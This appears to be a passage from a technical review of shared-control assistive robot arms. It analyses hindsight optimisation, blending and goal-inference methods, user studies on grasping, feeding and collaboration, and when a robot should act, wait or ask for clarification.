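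Squared distance can be less cautious than plain distance. Suppose a cup is 10 cm to the left with a probability of 0.9 of being the goal, and a canteen is a metre to the right with a probability of 0.1. With plain distance, the cup pulls the hand nine times as hard as the canteen. With squared distance, the pull also grows with distance, so the canteen pulls slightly harder ($0.1 \times 100$ against $0.9 \times 10$) and the hand moves away from the more likely goal. Plain distance is also easier to interpret, since at constant speed it is proportional to the time the movement takes.

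### Hauser's earlier method

Before Javdani and colleagues' work, Hauser (2013) used squared distance in *Recognition, prediction, and planning for assisted teleoperation of freeform tasks*. His system chose how to help using its whole belief about the person's goal, and Javdani and colleagues describe their own system as following it. Hauser wanted to support infinitely many possible goals, such as any position the hand might reach for, within a few types of task, including reaching, turning and picking up. His system predicts both the type of task and its details. A planner then finds the path with the lowest expected cost, the robot follows it for a while, and the system updates its prediction and plans again.

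With squared distance, this planning is easy even for a large number of goals, because

$$\sum_g b(g)\,\lVert x-g\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar g\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average position of the goals, weighted by probability. The planner can replace the whole belief with one point and head for it. This is convenient, but, as with Genua and colleagues' entropy-based controller, there may be nothing at that point to grasp.

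Hauser's planner chooses each path as if no more information will come, while Javdani and colleagues' hindsight optimisation chooses each action as if the goal will be known straight away. For the same cost function, the true expected cost lies between the two methods' estimates, because the robot can always ignore new information and can do no better than learn the goal immediately. In the earlier example with two goals a metre away, the upper limit is 2 and the lower limit is 1. Someone who steers continuously reveals the goal gradually, but probably soon enough to bring the true cost closer to the lower limit. Hindsight optimisation is also more flexible than Hauser's planner, since it works with any cost function for which the designer can compute a cost-to-go.

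### What the controller computes in each cycle

The averaging rule still needs a cost-to-go for each goal, which depends on what the person will do next. Javdani and colleagues describe two assumptions the designer can make about this. The designer can assume the person and the robot will both keep acting, predict the person's pushes with the noisily optimal user model, and learn the resulting costs by simulation. Or the designer can assume the person will let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish alone.

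The experiments used the simpler assumption that the robot works alone, although it is plainly false. The cost-to-go can then be calculated from geometry, because a robot that knows the goal just moves towards it. The assumption also limits the harm from errors in the user model, which can distort the belief but not the cost of reaching each object. However, the lower bound no longer strictly holds for a person who keeps steering, because their input might get the hand to the goal sooner than the robot could alone.

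The cost function in their experiments was

$$C(d) = \begin{cases} \beta & d > \delta \\ \beta\, d/\delta & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target, $\delta$ is the distance at which the cost starts to fall, and $\beta$ is the constant cost. If the robot moves straight at the target with speed $v$, adding up this cost along the way gives

$$V(d) = \frac{\beta}{v} \times \begin{cases} d - \delta/2 & d > \delta \\ d^2/(2\delta) & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

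So the cost-to-go is linear in distance when the hand is far away and squared when it is near. This combines the two kinds of behaviour on the line. As long as the hand is more than $\delta$ from both goals, the robot drifts towards the likelier one. Once it comes within $\delta$ of that goal, the pull weakens, and the robot stops where the two pulls balance, at a distance of

$$d = \delta\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

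where $p$ is now the probability of the likelier goal. If $\delta$ is 6 cm, the hand stops 4 cm short when $p$ is 0.6, 2 cm short when it is 0.75, and less than 1 cm short when it is 0.9. The robot travels most of the way on weak evidence but leaves the last few centimetres until it is surer. The weakening pull also helps when the robot is certain, because a pull that stayed at full strength right up to the target would make the hand overshoot and shake.

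Next, the controller has to find the action with the lowest average cost. Javdani and colleagues often cannot calculate this directly, so they follow the gradient, which means moving in the direction in which the expected cost falls most steeply. Their cost function also includes a penalty equal to the square of the robot's departure from the person's command. Over a single cycle the hand moves only a few millimetres, so the cost-to-go is almost a straight slope, and the best compromise between the slope and the penalty is to add the velocity

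$$a = -k\sum_g b(g)\,\nabla V_g(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla V_g(x)$ points in the direction in which the cost-to-go for goal $g$ rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the hand in the opposite direction. The robot's contribution is the average of the velocities that would suit each goal, weighted by the belief, which gives the 97% in the earlier example. A controller that minimised cost subject only to a speed limit would go forward at 100%, and on the line it would move at full speed towards the likelier goal even if that goal's probability were 0.51.

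The constant $k$ depends on how heavily the designer penalises the robot for departing from the person's command. Like an arbitration function, it helps set the balance between the person's command and the robot's assistance, and the designer still has to choose it. But $k$ doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. When uncertainty slows the robot, it is because the possible goals favour movements in different directions.

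These calculations are quick. With three objects and 16 ways to grasp each one, the controller needs 48 costs and slopes per cycle, or 2,400 a second at 50 cycles a second. This speed makes up for some of the method's crudeness, because the controller recalculates everything a fiftieth of a second later, when the person may have pushed the other way.

The calculation ignores obstacles. Its cost depends only on the distance to the target, so it does not penalise the robot for hitting a vase in the way. Javdani and colleagues expected that adding collision avoidance to the cost function might improve performance. It would also make the cost-to-go harder to compute, because the best path might no longer be a straight line.

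### Many ways to grasp the goal

The controller averages over goals because it doesn't know which one the person wants. It has no reason to average over the targets of a single goal. Someone who wants the cup will accept any good grasp, so the robot can take the easiest one. Javdani and colleagues therefore define the cost-to-go for a goal as the lowest cost-to-go among its targets:

$$V_g(x) = \min_{\kappa \in g} V_\kappa(x)$$

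If the hand is 12 cm from a grasp on the cup's rim and 15 cm from one on its handle, the distance to the cup is 12 cm. If the canteen is 20 cm away and the belief is 0.6 for the cup and 0.4 for the canteen, the expected distance is $0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 20$, or 15.2 cm. The handle has no effect until the hand comes closer to it than to the rim. If the controller averaged the two grasps instead, it would pull the hand towards a point between them.

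Javdani and colleagues prove that this minimum is the exact cost-to-go for the goal if the arm moves predictably. They set the cost of each step to the cost for whichever target has the lowest cost-to-go from the next state. The total cannot be more than the lowest cost-to-go among the targets, because the robot could go straight to that target. They show that it cannot be less by working backwards from the last step. For any target, the cost of one step plus the cost-to-go afterwards is never below the cost-to-go before that step, so switching between targets on the way cannot reduce the total.

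The condition matters because switching can help if the arm's movement is partly random. Suppose the hand is 10 cm from each of two grasps on opposite sides, and a disturbance is about to knock it 2 cm towards one or the other with equal probability. A robot committed to one grasp will have 10 cm left on average, but a robot that can choose after the disturbance will have 8 cm left either way, which is less than the 10 cm the minimum formula would give.

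When the controller infers the goal, it still combines the targets with the soft minimum, because the person might be heading for any of them. Both calculations can start from the same costs for the individual targets. In the experiments, Javdani and colleagues used Dragan and Srinivasa's approximation around the best path, which let them replace each target's soft cost-to-go with the ordinary one.

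In one trial from the grasping experiment, the person did not touch the joystick at first, and the robot moved the hand to the position with the lowest expected cost while the belief stayed the same. When the person pushed forward, the hand moved forward, the objects in that direction became more probable, and the position of lowest expected cost shifted towards them. A push to the left shifted it again. The robot began to turn the hand to grasp an object only when that object had become much more probable than the others.

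## Does helping early work better than waiting for confidence?

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with predict-then-act methods in three user studies. In two, people steered a robot arm by joystick, and in the third, a person and a robot worked side by side on separate jobs. Hindsight optimisation saved time in the joystick studies but not in the third, and people's opinions of it depended heavily on the task.

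### Grasping a canteen, a block or a cup

The ten participants in the grasping study had all worked with robots, but none had used this system. They held a joystick in each hand. The right one moved the robot's hand across the table, the left one raised and lowered it, and a button closed the fingers, so participants never had to switch modes. The assistance turned the wrist, which neither joystick controlled.

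Both methods used the same goal predictor, but hindsight optimisation helped from the start, while blending gave no help until the hand came within a set distance of an object. After some practice, each participant used each method to pick up each of the three objects once, and half of them began with blending. The researchers called the systems "method1" and "method2" but note that the difference was obvious as soon as the first trial began.

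Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation ($F(1,9)=12.98$, $p=0.006$) and moved the joysticks significantly less ($F(1,9)=7.76$, $p=0.021$). These figures cover only successful grasps, because the researchers repeated the two failed trials with each method. Hindsight optimisation saved the most time in the trials that were slowest with blending. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, since an unusually slow blending trial produces a large difference whatever happens with the other method.

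Participants leaned towards blending, although the researchers had expected them to prefer hindsight optimisation, the faster method, as most people had preferred faster methods in earlier studies. When participants rated how much they would like to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7, blending averaged 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but with ten participants only a large difference would have been significant.

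Participants noticed that hindsight optimisation was faster, but felt more in control with blending. One said that hindsight optimisation took practice and then made things a little quicker, but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Another reported unexpected movements. The two methods differed less on whether participants felt the robot did what they wanted, so some people apparently agreed with the robot's movements without feeling that they had caused those movements themselves.

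In the recordings, some of the people who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot control most of the movement and pushed only to correct it. One of them never pushed along one of the three axes, because the robot always moved the right way along it for every object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the same assistance. For one of them, the researchers calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the goal, and the person's pushes sometimes opposed that movement too. Better goal prediction would not have removed this conflict, because the person was trying to reach the same object by a different route from the robot's.

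One participant disliked hindsight optimisation at first, came to prefer it slightly, and thought more experience might strengthen that preference. Three scored grasps per method are too few to test whether it would.

### Feeding with a fork

In the feeding study, 23 able-bodied people used a joystick with control modes to bring a fork to one of three bites of food. Each tried direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy.

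Blending gave no help for 69% of the time. Its confidence took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the level at which the robot began to assist. With hindsight optimisation, people finished the whole movement in 18.5 seconds on average, about 11 seconds less than blending took to start helping. This time people preferred hindsight optimisation to blending.

The order of the easy and hard steps probably explains the reversal. In the grasping study, the part without help was easy because the person only had to push the hand forward towards the objects. The robot then helped with the last part, where the wrist had to turn. In the feeding study, the tedious rotation came first. The person had to use several control modes to turn the fork while it was still too far from the food for blending to help. The robot could have started turning it without knowing which bite the person wanted.

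This also fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people favoured aggressive help on hard tasks and were divided on easy ones. But the two studies differed in more than the order of the work. In one, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks and no modes, and in the other, a different and larger group used one joystick with three modes. No one varied when the hard part came while keeping everything else the same.

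### What the comparison isolates

The joystick studies compared hindsight optimisation with one version of blending, whose confidence depended only on the distance to the nearest target. The two methods therefore differed both in when the robot helped and in whether it took all the goals into account. A blending system with a longer distance threshold, or with confidence based on the belief over goals, would have helped sooner. If hindsight optimisation still beat that system, averaging over goals would explain the advantage. Without such a test, the results mainly show that a robot should not wait to help until it is close to an object. That delay slowed people down in Genua and colleagues' experiment even when the controller knew the goal.

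Some of the time saved may also come from how the methods combine commands, rather than from how they handle uncertainty about the goal. Hindsight optimisation adds the robot's velocity to the person's, while blending takes a weighted average. If the person and the robot both command 10 cm per second straight ahead, the hand moves at 20 cm per second with hindsight optimisation and 10 with blending, unless the controller caps its speed.

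### Speed and the feeling of control

A robot that helps from the start controls more of the movement, and that alone may make people feel less in control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested the effect of more help using a robot that always had the correct goal, so wrong guesses played no part. The robot blended the direction of the person's joystick push with the straight-line direction to the object, and moved only while the person was pushing.

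The 24 participants grasped a small can with the robot's share of control set at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, without being told which. After each trial they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Ratings fell as the robot's share rose, with most of the drop in the middle of the range. The hand also took a shorter path when the robot had a larger share, so people tended to feel more in control when they performed worse ($r=0.52$ between rating and path length). Treating the 120 trials as independent, although each person contributed five, makes this correlation look more certain than it is. In some trials the robot had a large share and the path was close to the shortest possible, yet the person's rating was still above neutral.

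Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor how much control a person feels by measuring the angle between the person's push and the hand's movement. They base the idea on the comparator model, a theory in cognitive science that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. In their data, people who felt little control had usually seen the hand move at a large angle to their push.

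The same measure may explain the grasping results. In the earlier example with two equally likely goals ahead of the hand, hindsight optimisation moves the hand forward at 97% of full speed. If the person pushes directly to the right at full speed to line the hand up first, the hand moves diagonally, at 44 degrees to the push. A blending system that is not yet confident moves the hand exactly where the person pushes. The forward movement is useful for both goals, but the person did not ask for it at that moment.

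In a second part of the experiment, participants could set the robot's share themselves with a dial, which started at 50%. The average setting was at or near 50% in 54% of the 192 trials, close to 100% in 20%, and at zero, where the person steered alone, in 5%. In two thirds of trials, people did not change the setting. Collier and colleagues think that the starting value may have influenced people, and that using the dial while steering may have been too much effort. They had also told participants that speed did not matter, which removed the main reason to accept more help.

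Collier and colleagues caution that disabled people may experience control differently, so the results may not apply to them. Two studies they describe suggest that disabled users also value control. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control and full autonomy over three weeks. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In a study of robot-assisted feeding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people with mobility impairments tended to prefer the modes that took more effort and gave them more control. Neither study tested hindsight optimisation, but both are reasons not to assume that people who need a robot to eat would share the preferences of the able-bodied participants in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study.

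### Wrapping and stamping boxes

In the third study, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016), the person worked alongside the robot rather than steering it. Four boxes stood in a row between them. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and the robot stamped it. Neither could easily work on a box while the other was using it. The robot tracked the person's hand with a camera to infer which box they were reaching for, and had to go to a different one.

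Only the cost function needed to change. If the person is reaching for box $g_h$, the robot's cost-to-go is the lowest among the boxes the person is not using:

$$V(x, g_h) = \min_{g_r \neq g_h} V_{g_r}(x)$$

The robot averages this over its belief about $g_h$, as before. Suppose the robot's hand is 20 cm from the first box, 30 cm from the second and further from the others, and the person is equally likely to be reaching for the first or the second. The robot will need whichever of the two the person leaves, so its expected distance is 25 cm. It can start moving roughly toward both.

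The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had at least a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then chose a different box and stamped it without checking whether the person had changed goals. A third version ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a preset random order. Each of the 28 participants worked with all three. The researchers excluded two who did not follow instructions and omitted five others from the distance measurements because of tracking errors.

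| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

In the distance measurements, a collision meant that the person's hand and the robot's came within 8 cm, whether or not they touched. Collisions took up only 0.44% of the time on average with predict-then-act, but this was significantly more than with hindsight optimisation, which had none. The number of trials with a collision is a better measure of the difference, because even a brief collision matters to someone working next to a robot arm.

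People also spent significantly less time waiting for the robot, with their hands idle for an average of 0.46 seconds under hindsight optimisation and 1.62 seconds under the fixed order. But the pair took 7.3 seconds longer in total than with the fixed order. Pellegrinelli and colleagues attribute the robot's slowness to its constant replanning. In their analysis, hindsight optimisation took significantly longer overall than the fixed order but not than predict-then-act, while Javdani and colleagues reported in 2017 that it took significantly longer than both. The researchers suggest that people worked faster alongside the hindsight-optimisation robot, which partly made up for the delay, but the differences in people's working times were not significant.

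The method did not significantly affect participants' ratings for safety and collaboration, but collisions did. Averaged over all trials, the ratings were about 5.1 out of 7 for the fixed order, 5.2 for predict-then-act and 5.3 for hindsight optimisation. In trials without a collision, the fixed order had the highest average rating, at 5.6, but its rating dropped to 4.4 in trials with one. Participants seem to have cared about avoiding collisions, but not much about how the robot avoided them.

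The benefit may not come from using the whole belief. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching the person once it had chosen a box, and it used a different motion planner. A robot that committed to the most likely box but kept checking its choice might have avoided most of the collisions too. The study is good evidence for updating the belief while the robot moves, but weaker evidence for acting before the robot is confident.

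### Later comparisons

The next direct comparison, *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020), used simulated people. Its program searched for situations in which shared control fails by varying the positions of two or three bottles on a table and how much the simulated person strayed from a straight path. Each run tried 10,000 combinations and, for each level of difficulty, kept the one in which the robot took longest to reach the right bottle.

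Hindsight optimisation worked well when the bottles were far apart and the person steered accurately, but it failed when the bottles were close together and the steering was noisy. The hand could also stall at the nearer of two bottles in a line, even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. The person could then free the hand only by pushing hard against the robot.

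Blending failed in a different way, hitting obstacles when the person and the robot chose to pass them on opposite sides, as Trautman had predicted. Fontaine and Nikolaidis write that hindsight optimisation avoided such collisions because it treated the person's input only as evidence of their goal, and the robot's own policy determined the movement. That advantage would not necessarily apply to the grasping study, where the person's command also moved the hand and the cost function ignored obstacles. The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show which method would fail more often in ordinary use.

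A more recent test with people was less favourable to hindsight optimisation. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants used a keyboard to steer through a simulated environment without help, with hindsight optimisation, and with a new method that gives little help while the goals are still far away. In nearly 1,500 successful trials, the new method was significantly faster than both steering alone ($p=0.0007$) and hindsight optimisation ($p<0.0001$). People also pressed fewer keys with it and took a shorter route.

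This is evidence against a general rule that earlier help is better. However, the task was navigation, which did not require people to turn a wrist or switch modes, so the early part of the movement was probably not the hard part. The researchers also combined hindsight optimisation with an artificial potential field, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, and the field alone could have slowed people down.

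Other recent studies compared new systems with different alternatives, so they don't show whether the advantage over blending has lasted. *SAPS* tested blending, takeover and a rule based on the angle between the two commands against direct teleoperation, with 14 able-bodied users and a case study in one user's home. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* compared its system with two earlier learned methods, unassisted control and a version in which people adjusted the amount of help themselves.

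Fu and colleagues compared a system that tracks many possible goals at once with direct teleoperation and two other assistance systems, *SAPS* and CASPER. Eleven of their 12 users preferred the new system, and the other preferred direct teleoperation. Users complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with the wrong goals. They found the new system about as intuitive as direct teleoperation, which suggests that early help need not feel like a loss of control if it usually suits what the person is doing.

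There is even less evidence from disabled users. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot that people with little or no use of their limbs control at home through electrical signals from their muscles. Its shared control helps line the robot up with objects and does not use hindsight optimisation. Average times were lower than with direct teleoperation on two of three tasks. They were higher on the third, which the user had practised with the assistance only once, and the researchers think that learning to use it may slow people down at first. They say more testing is needed to establish the benefits at home, especially testing of how well an experienced user can adapt to a new task.

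## When confidence is low, should the robot act, wait or ask?

Suppose the robot's belief is 0.4 for the cup, 0.35 for the canteen and 0.25 for the block, so its best guess is more likely to be wrong than right. If all three objects are ahead of the hand, the robot should act, because moving forward helps with any of them and is easy to reverse. If the hand is already among the objects, each one requires a different movement. The robot should then wait if the person is about to push the joystick towards one of them. If the person's pushes are unlikely to reveal the goal soon, for example because the joystick is in a mode that only raises and tilts the hand, the robot should ask which object the person wants.

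An action can suit most of the likely goals and still be a bad risk if it can't be reversed. Moving an arm 5 cm too far delays the person by a second or two, but emptying a pitcher into the wrong glass can't be undone, which is why Fern and colleagues did not let their kitchen assistant pour.

### Why hindsight optimisation never pays for an answer

Suppose two goals are equally likely. The robot incurs a penalty of 10 for committing to the wrong goal and none for committing to the right one. Asking a question carries a penalty of 1.1, mostly for the interruption, and the answer reveals the goal. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 per step. Hindsight optimisation scores each choice as if the robot will know the goal immediately afterwards.

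| Choice | Hindsight score | True expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit to one goal | 5 | 5 |
| Ask | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Wait until the goal is clear | 1 | $1/q$ |

The robot waits because waiting has the lowest score, 1. If the person does nothing to indicate their goal, the belief is still even at the next step, so the scores don't change and the robot waits again.

In the last column, $q$ is the probability that a step of waiting reveals the goal. The robot then waits $1/q$ steps on average, so asking is better when $1/q$ is more than 1.1, which means $q$ is below about 0.91. The expected cost of waiting is 2 at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.1$ it is 10, twice the expected cost of choosing a goal by tossing a coin.

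The value of information is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the best choice. If the robot cannot wait, the answer to its question is worth 5, because it would otherwise have to guess. If it can wait, the answer is worth 5 or $1/q$, whichever is smaller. A question is worth asking when its answer is worth more than the question costs. Hindsight optimisation in effect values every answer at zero, because it assumes that the same information will arrive at no cost. Even if a wrong commitment cost 1,000 instead of 10, hindsight optimisation would still score waiting at 1 and asking at 1.1. The robot would ask if a question cost 0.9, but only because asking would then be the lowest-cost action for that step. Javdani and colleagues, citing Littman and colleagues, acknowledge that the method never gathers information deliberately and performs poorly where that is necessary.

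Looking one step further ahead fixes this example. Waiting leaves the goal unknown with probability $1-q$, and the lowest hindsight score is then 1, so the score for waiting becomes $1 + (1-q) = 2-q$. Asking still scores 1.1. The robot therefore asks when $q$ is below 0.9, which is almost exactly the right threshold. The same extra step helped Hauskrecht's simulated robot in a maze. But the designer now has to supply $q$ by predicting how often this person, with this joystick, will reveal the goal.

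### When waiting is good enough

Javdani and colleagues argue that $q$ is usually high in shared control because the person keeps pushing the joystick. The pushes also tend to reveal the goal when it matters, because when the best actions for each goal differ, a push that suits one goal is wasteful for the others. Aronson and Admoni's proof supports this by showing that people are more likely to give the input that identifies their goal when more depends on it.

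The alternatives also have drawbacks. To gather information by moving, the robot would have to move its hand to a place where people with different goals would push in very different directions, whether or not the person wanted to go there. Asking would interrupt the person, and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle to consult at will. With a good joystick and an attentive user, a decisive push might take half a second and a spoken question and answer three seconds, so a robot that asked whenever it was unsure would also be slow.

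The defence fails when the person's inputs stop or carry no information. A person whose joystick is in the wrong mode cannot push towards the cup, even when much depends on it. Someone who steers with a headrest switch can send only one direction at a time. The defence is also weak just before an irreversible step, when a small remaining chance of error can justify a question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people valued spoken confirmation when a mistake would have been serious.

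### What silence means

People often stop pushing the controls. They may have let go because the arm is already heading for the right object, because they are looking at something else, or because they can't push. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, mention fatigue, motor impairments and pauses to switch control modes as common reasons why people who use assistive arms stop.

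Gopinath and Argall compare how three predictors behave when the person gives no input. One scores the path so far, and its belief barely changes. Another uses Bayes' rule but allows for people changing their minds. Its belief drifts towards the long-run share of time that its model predicts people will spend on each goal, which may favour one object for no good reason. Their predictor uses equations from a theory of how groups of neurons hold information, and its belief decays to equal probabilities at a rate the designer sets.

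They justify the decay by the principle of maximum entropy, arguing that without new commands the old information is out of date. This is reasonable if the goal may have changed. But if the goal stays fixed, as in a hidden-goal MDP, the earlier pushes remain just as informative and the belief should not decay. In a system that gives more help when it is more confident, the decay also reduces the help a person gets when they let go because the arm is doing well.

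In 500 simulated trials with three to five goals, Gopinath and Argall's predictor was right 87.46% of the time, the Bayesian one 87.43% and the path-based one 59.15%. The simulated person's goal kept changing, which puts a predictor that never discards old evidence at a disadvantage. More importantly, the researchers left the silent periods out of the score, so the figures don't show which way of handling silence is best.

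A lack of input is evidence that the robot has the right goal only to the extent that the person would have corrected a wrong one. Suppose the cup and the canteen are equally likely goals, and the arm starts moving towards the cup. A person who wants the cup leaves the stick alone, while one who wants the canteen, and is watching and able to push, leaves it alone for one second with probability 0.2. One second without input then raises the probability that the person wants the cup from 0.5 to 0.83.

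Now suppose there is an even chance that the person is looking away or cannot push. Someone who wants the canteen is then silent with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 0.6, and a silent second raises the probability of the cup only to 0.63. Further silence adds little, because it also makes it more likely that the person isn't paying attention, and the probability of the cup never exceeds two thirds. A controller that treated each second as independent evidence, multiplying the odds of the canteen by 0.6 every time, would reach 0.93 for the cup after five seconds.

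If the robot is two-thirds confident that the person wants the cup, it can keep moving slowly towards it, since the person can still stop it or steer it back. Before it closes its fingers or pours, it should find out whether anyone is there to object. Asking a question is a good way to check, because an attentive person who wants the cup will answer but has no reason to push the joystick when the robot is already heading for it.

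### Putting the person where their inputs reveal more

A robot can also gather information without asking, by changing how much the person's next push will reveal about their goal. Gopinath and Argall do this by having the robot choose the control mode. Suppose the cup is to the left of the hand and the block is equally far to the right. In a mode that raises and lowers the hand, a person would be equally likely to make the same push whether they wanted the cup or the block. In a mode that moves the hand sideways, a single push leaves little doubt about which object they want.

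Their algorithm simulates the belief's response to a steady push along each dimension $k$ that the person could control, once in each direction, and gives the dimension a score:

$$D_k = w\,\Gamma_k\Lambda_k\Omega_k + (1-w)\,\Upsilon_k$$

$\Gamma_k$ is the highest probability in the simulated belief, $\Lambda_k$ is the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities, and $\Omega_k$ is the gap between the top two. $\Upsilon_k$ measures how quickly the probabilities would keep separating if the push continued. The weight $w$ was 0.5 in their system. In the example, an upward push leaves both objects at 0.5, so $\Omega_k$ is zero, which makes the first term zero. If a push to the left would give 0.8 and 0.2, the first three quantities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and their product is 0.29. The algorithm adds up the scores for both directions and all the dimensions in each mode, and picks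 the mode with the highest total.

The formula is a rule of thumb. It measures how far apart the probabilities would move, but ignores whether knowing the goal would change the help the robot gives and whether the chosen mode is useful for the task. Still, changing mode has little downside because it doesn't move the arm, so it avoids dragging the hand somewhere the person did not want to go. Gopinath and Argall first presented the method in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, where they call the idea "inverse legibility". Legible robot motion lets a person infer the robot's intention, whereas this method aims to help the robot infer the person's intention from their input.

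Eight people tested the method by steering a six-dimensional arm with a five-mode joystick and with a seven-mode headrest switch array. In one task, they reached for one of five objects. In the other, they poured a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. Pressing a button switched the arm to the most informative mode, and the researchers asked participants to press it at least once per trial. In both conditions, the robot blended in more help as its confidence rose.

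With the head array, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons when they had this option. With the joystick, they switched modes less often themselves, but the presses needed to request the informative mode cancelled out the saving. Completion times did not differ significantly. The robot's average share of control also did not differ significantly, at 0.27 with the option and 0.25 without it, so the method had little effect on how soon the robot could help. Participants failed in 12 of 160 trials with the option and 2 of 96 without it.

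People made most of their requests early in a trial, when the robot had the least information about their goal. Some switched out of the informative mode without pushing, so the robot learned nothing, presumably because they wanted to get on with the task and needed a different mode next. Still, the result for the head array fits the idea that gathering information is most useful when the interface provides little.

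### Does the best level of help fall with uncertainty?

The advice to act under uncertainty seems to conflict with a theorem in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026). The paper's system, BRACE, blends the person's command with that of an expert policy, a program that can reach the goals by itself. A neural network sets the robot's share of control, $\alpha$, using the belief, the state and the nearby obstacles. According to the theorem, the best $\alpha$ falls as the entropy of the belief increases, and rises as obstacles leave less room for error.

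The proof depends on four assumptions:

- For each goal, the benefit of help is a smooth function of $\alpha$ that curves downwards around its peak.
- Extra help is worth more when the obstacles are tighter.
- The belief becomes more certain by shifting probability onto the true goal, so the robot is never confidently wrong.
- A little more help benefits the true goal more than it benefits the average goal.

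The result depends mainly on the last assumption, which the paper introduces only in an appendix, as "expert efficiency". The proof shows that the effect of certainty on the best $\alpha$ is proportional to the benefit of extra help for the true goal minus the average benefit of that help over all goals. If every goal calls for the same movement, this difference is zero. The assumption is then false, and uncertainty gives the robot no reason to help less.

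Two arrangements of the table make the difference clear. Let the cost be the squared difference between the hand's velocity and the ideal velocity for the true goal, and suppose the person is not pushing. First put one goal directly to the left and the other directly to the right. The robot commands full speed towards the likelier one, which has probability $p$, so the expected cost is

$$p\,(1-\alpha)^2 + (1-p)(1+\alpha)^2$$

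This is lowest at $\alpha = 2p-1$, so the best share is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9 and zero when the goals are equally likely, as the theorem implies.

In the earlier example, both goals were ahead of the hand, and the ideal velocity for each had a forward part of 0.97. If the robot commands full speed straight ahead in this case, the best share is 0.97 whatever the belief. Turning the fork in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study was similar because every bite required it.

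Another weakness of the proof is that, when it averages over the goals, it pairs each goal with the expert's command for that goal, although a real robot can send only one command at a time. Taken literally, this would make full help best at every level of uncertainty, provided the expert's command for each goal is the best one. The conclusion applies when the expert is heading for a single predicted goal and the question is how much weight to give a command that may be wrong. A controller that averages over the goals, as hindsight optimisation does, has already adjusted the command itself to allow for the uncertainty.

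In the first of BRACE's three experiments, 12 people used a game controller to steer a cursor around obstacles. DQN, one of the alternatives, learns to help by trial and error without an explicit list of goals. IDA intervenes only when it estimates that its own action is better than the person's.

| Kind of help | Successful trials | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Share set by the person | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
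| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

BRACE's average share of control rose from 0.28 at the start of a trial to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the training reward would encourage it anyway. The reward penalises help given far from the targets and subtracts $1.5\alpha^2$ everywhere, where $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control. Close to a target, it adds a bonus of $2.5\,\alpha\,p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely goal. With only this bonus and the $1.5\alpha^2$ penalty, the best share near a target is $0.83p$, so a network trained on this reward will help more when it is more confident, whether or not that is best for the person.

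The other two experiments used simulated users. In one, a two-jointed arm reached 4.8 goals a minute with BRACE, 3.7 with IDA and 2.4 without help. According to the paper, this tested robustness to noisy steering, with no real ambiguity about the goal. In the other, only one of three similar bins was correct, and BRACE put the object in it in 86% of trials, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. When the researchers withheld the belief from the part of the network that sets $\alpha$, success fell by 7.4% and trials took 26.9% longer.

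The experiments are good evidence that a system should use its belief to decide how much to help. They don't test whether it should hold back when all the goals call for the same movement, and hindsight optimisation was not one of the methods compared. There is a similar exception in the paper's second theorem, where using the whole belief loses its advantage over picking the most likely goal if every goal has the same best level of help.

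### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A simple rule is for the robot to ask whenever no option has a probability above 0.8. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Probabilities from large language models often aren't. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule called KnowNo that does not need calibrated probabilities. KnowNo is for robots that take spoken or written instructions. One of the paper's examples is "place the bowl in the microwave", when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

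A language model first proposes four possible next steps, to which the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo decides which options are plausible enough to keep by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases:

1. Collect scenarios like those the robot will face, and label the right option in each.
2. For each scenario, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model did badly.
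3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, and find the score that a proportion of about $1-\epsilon$ of the scenarios do not exceed.
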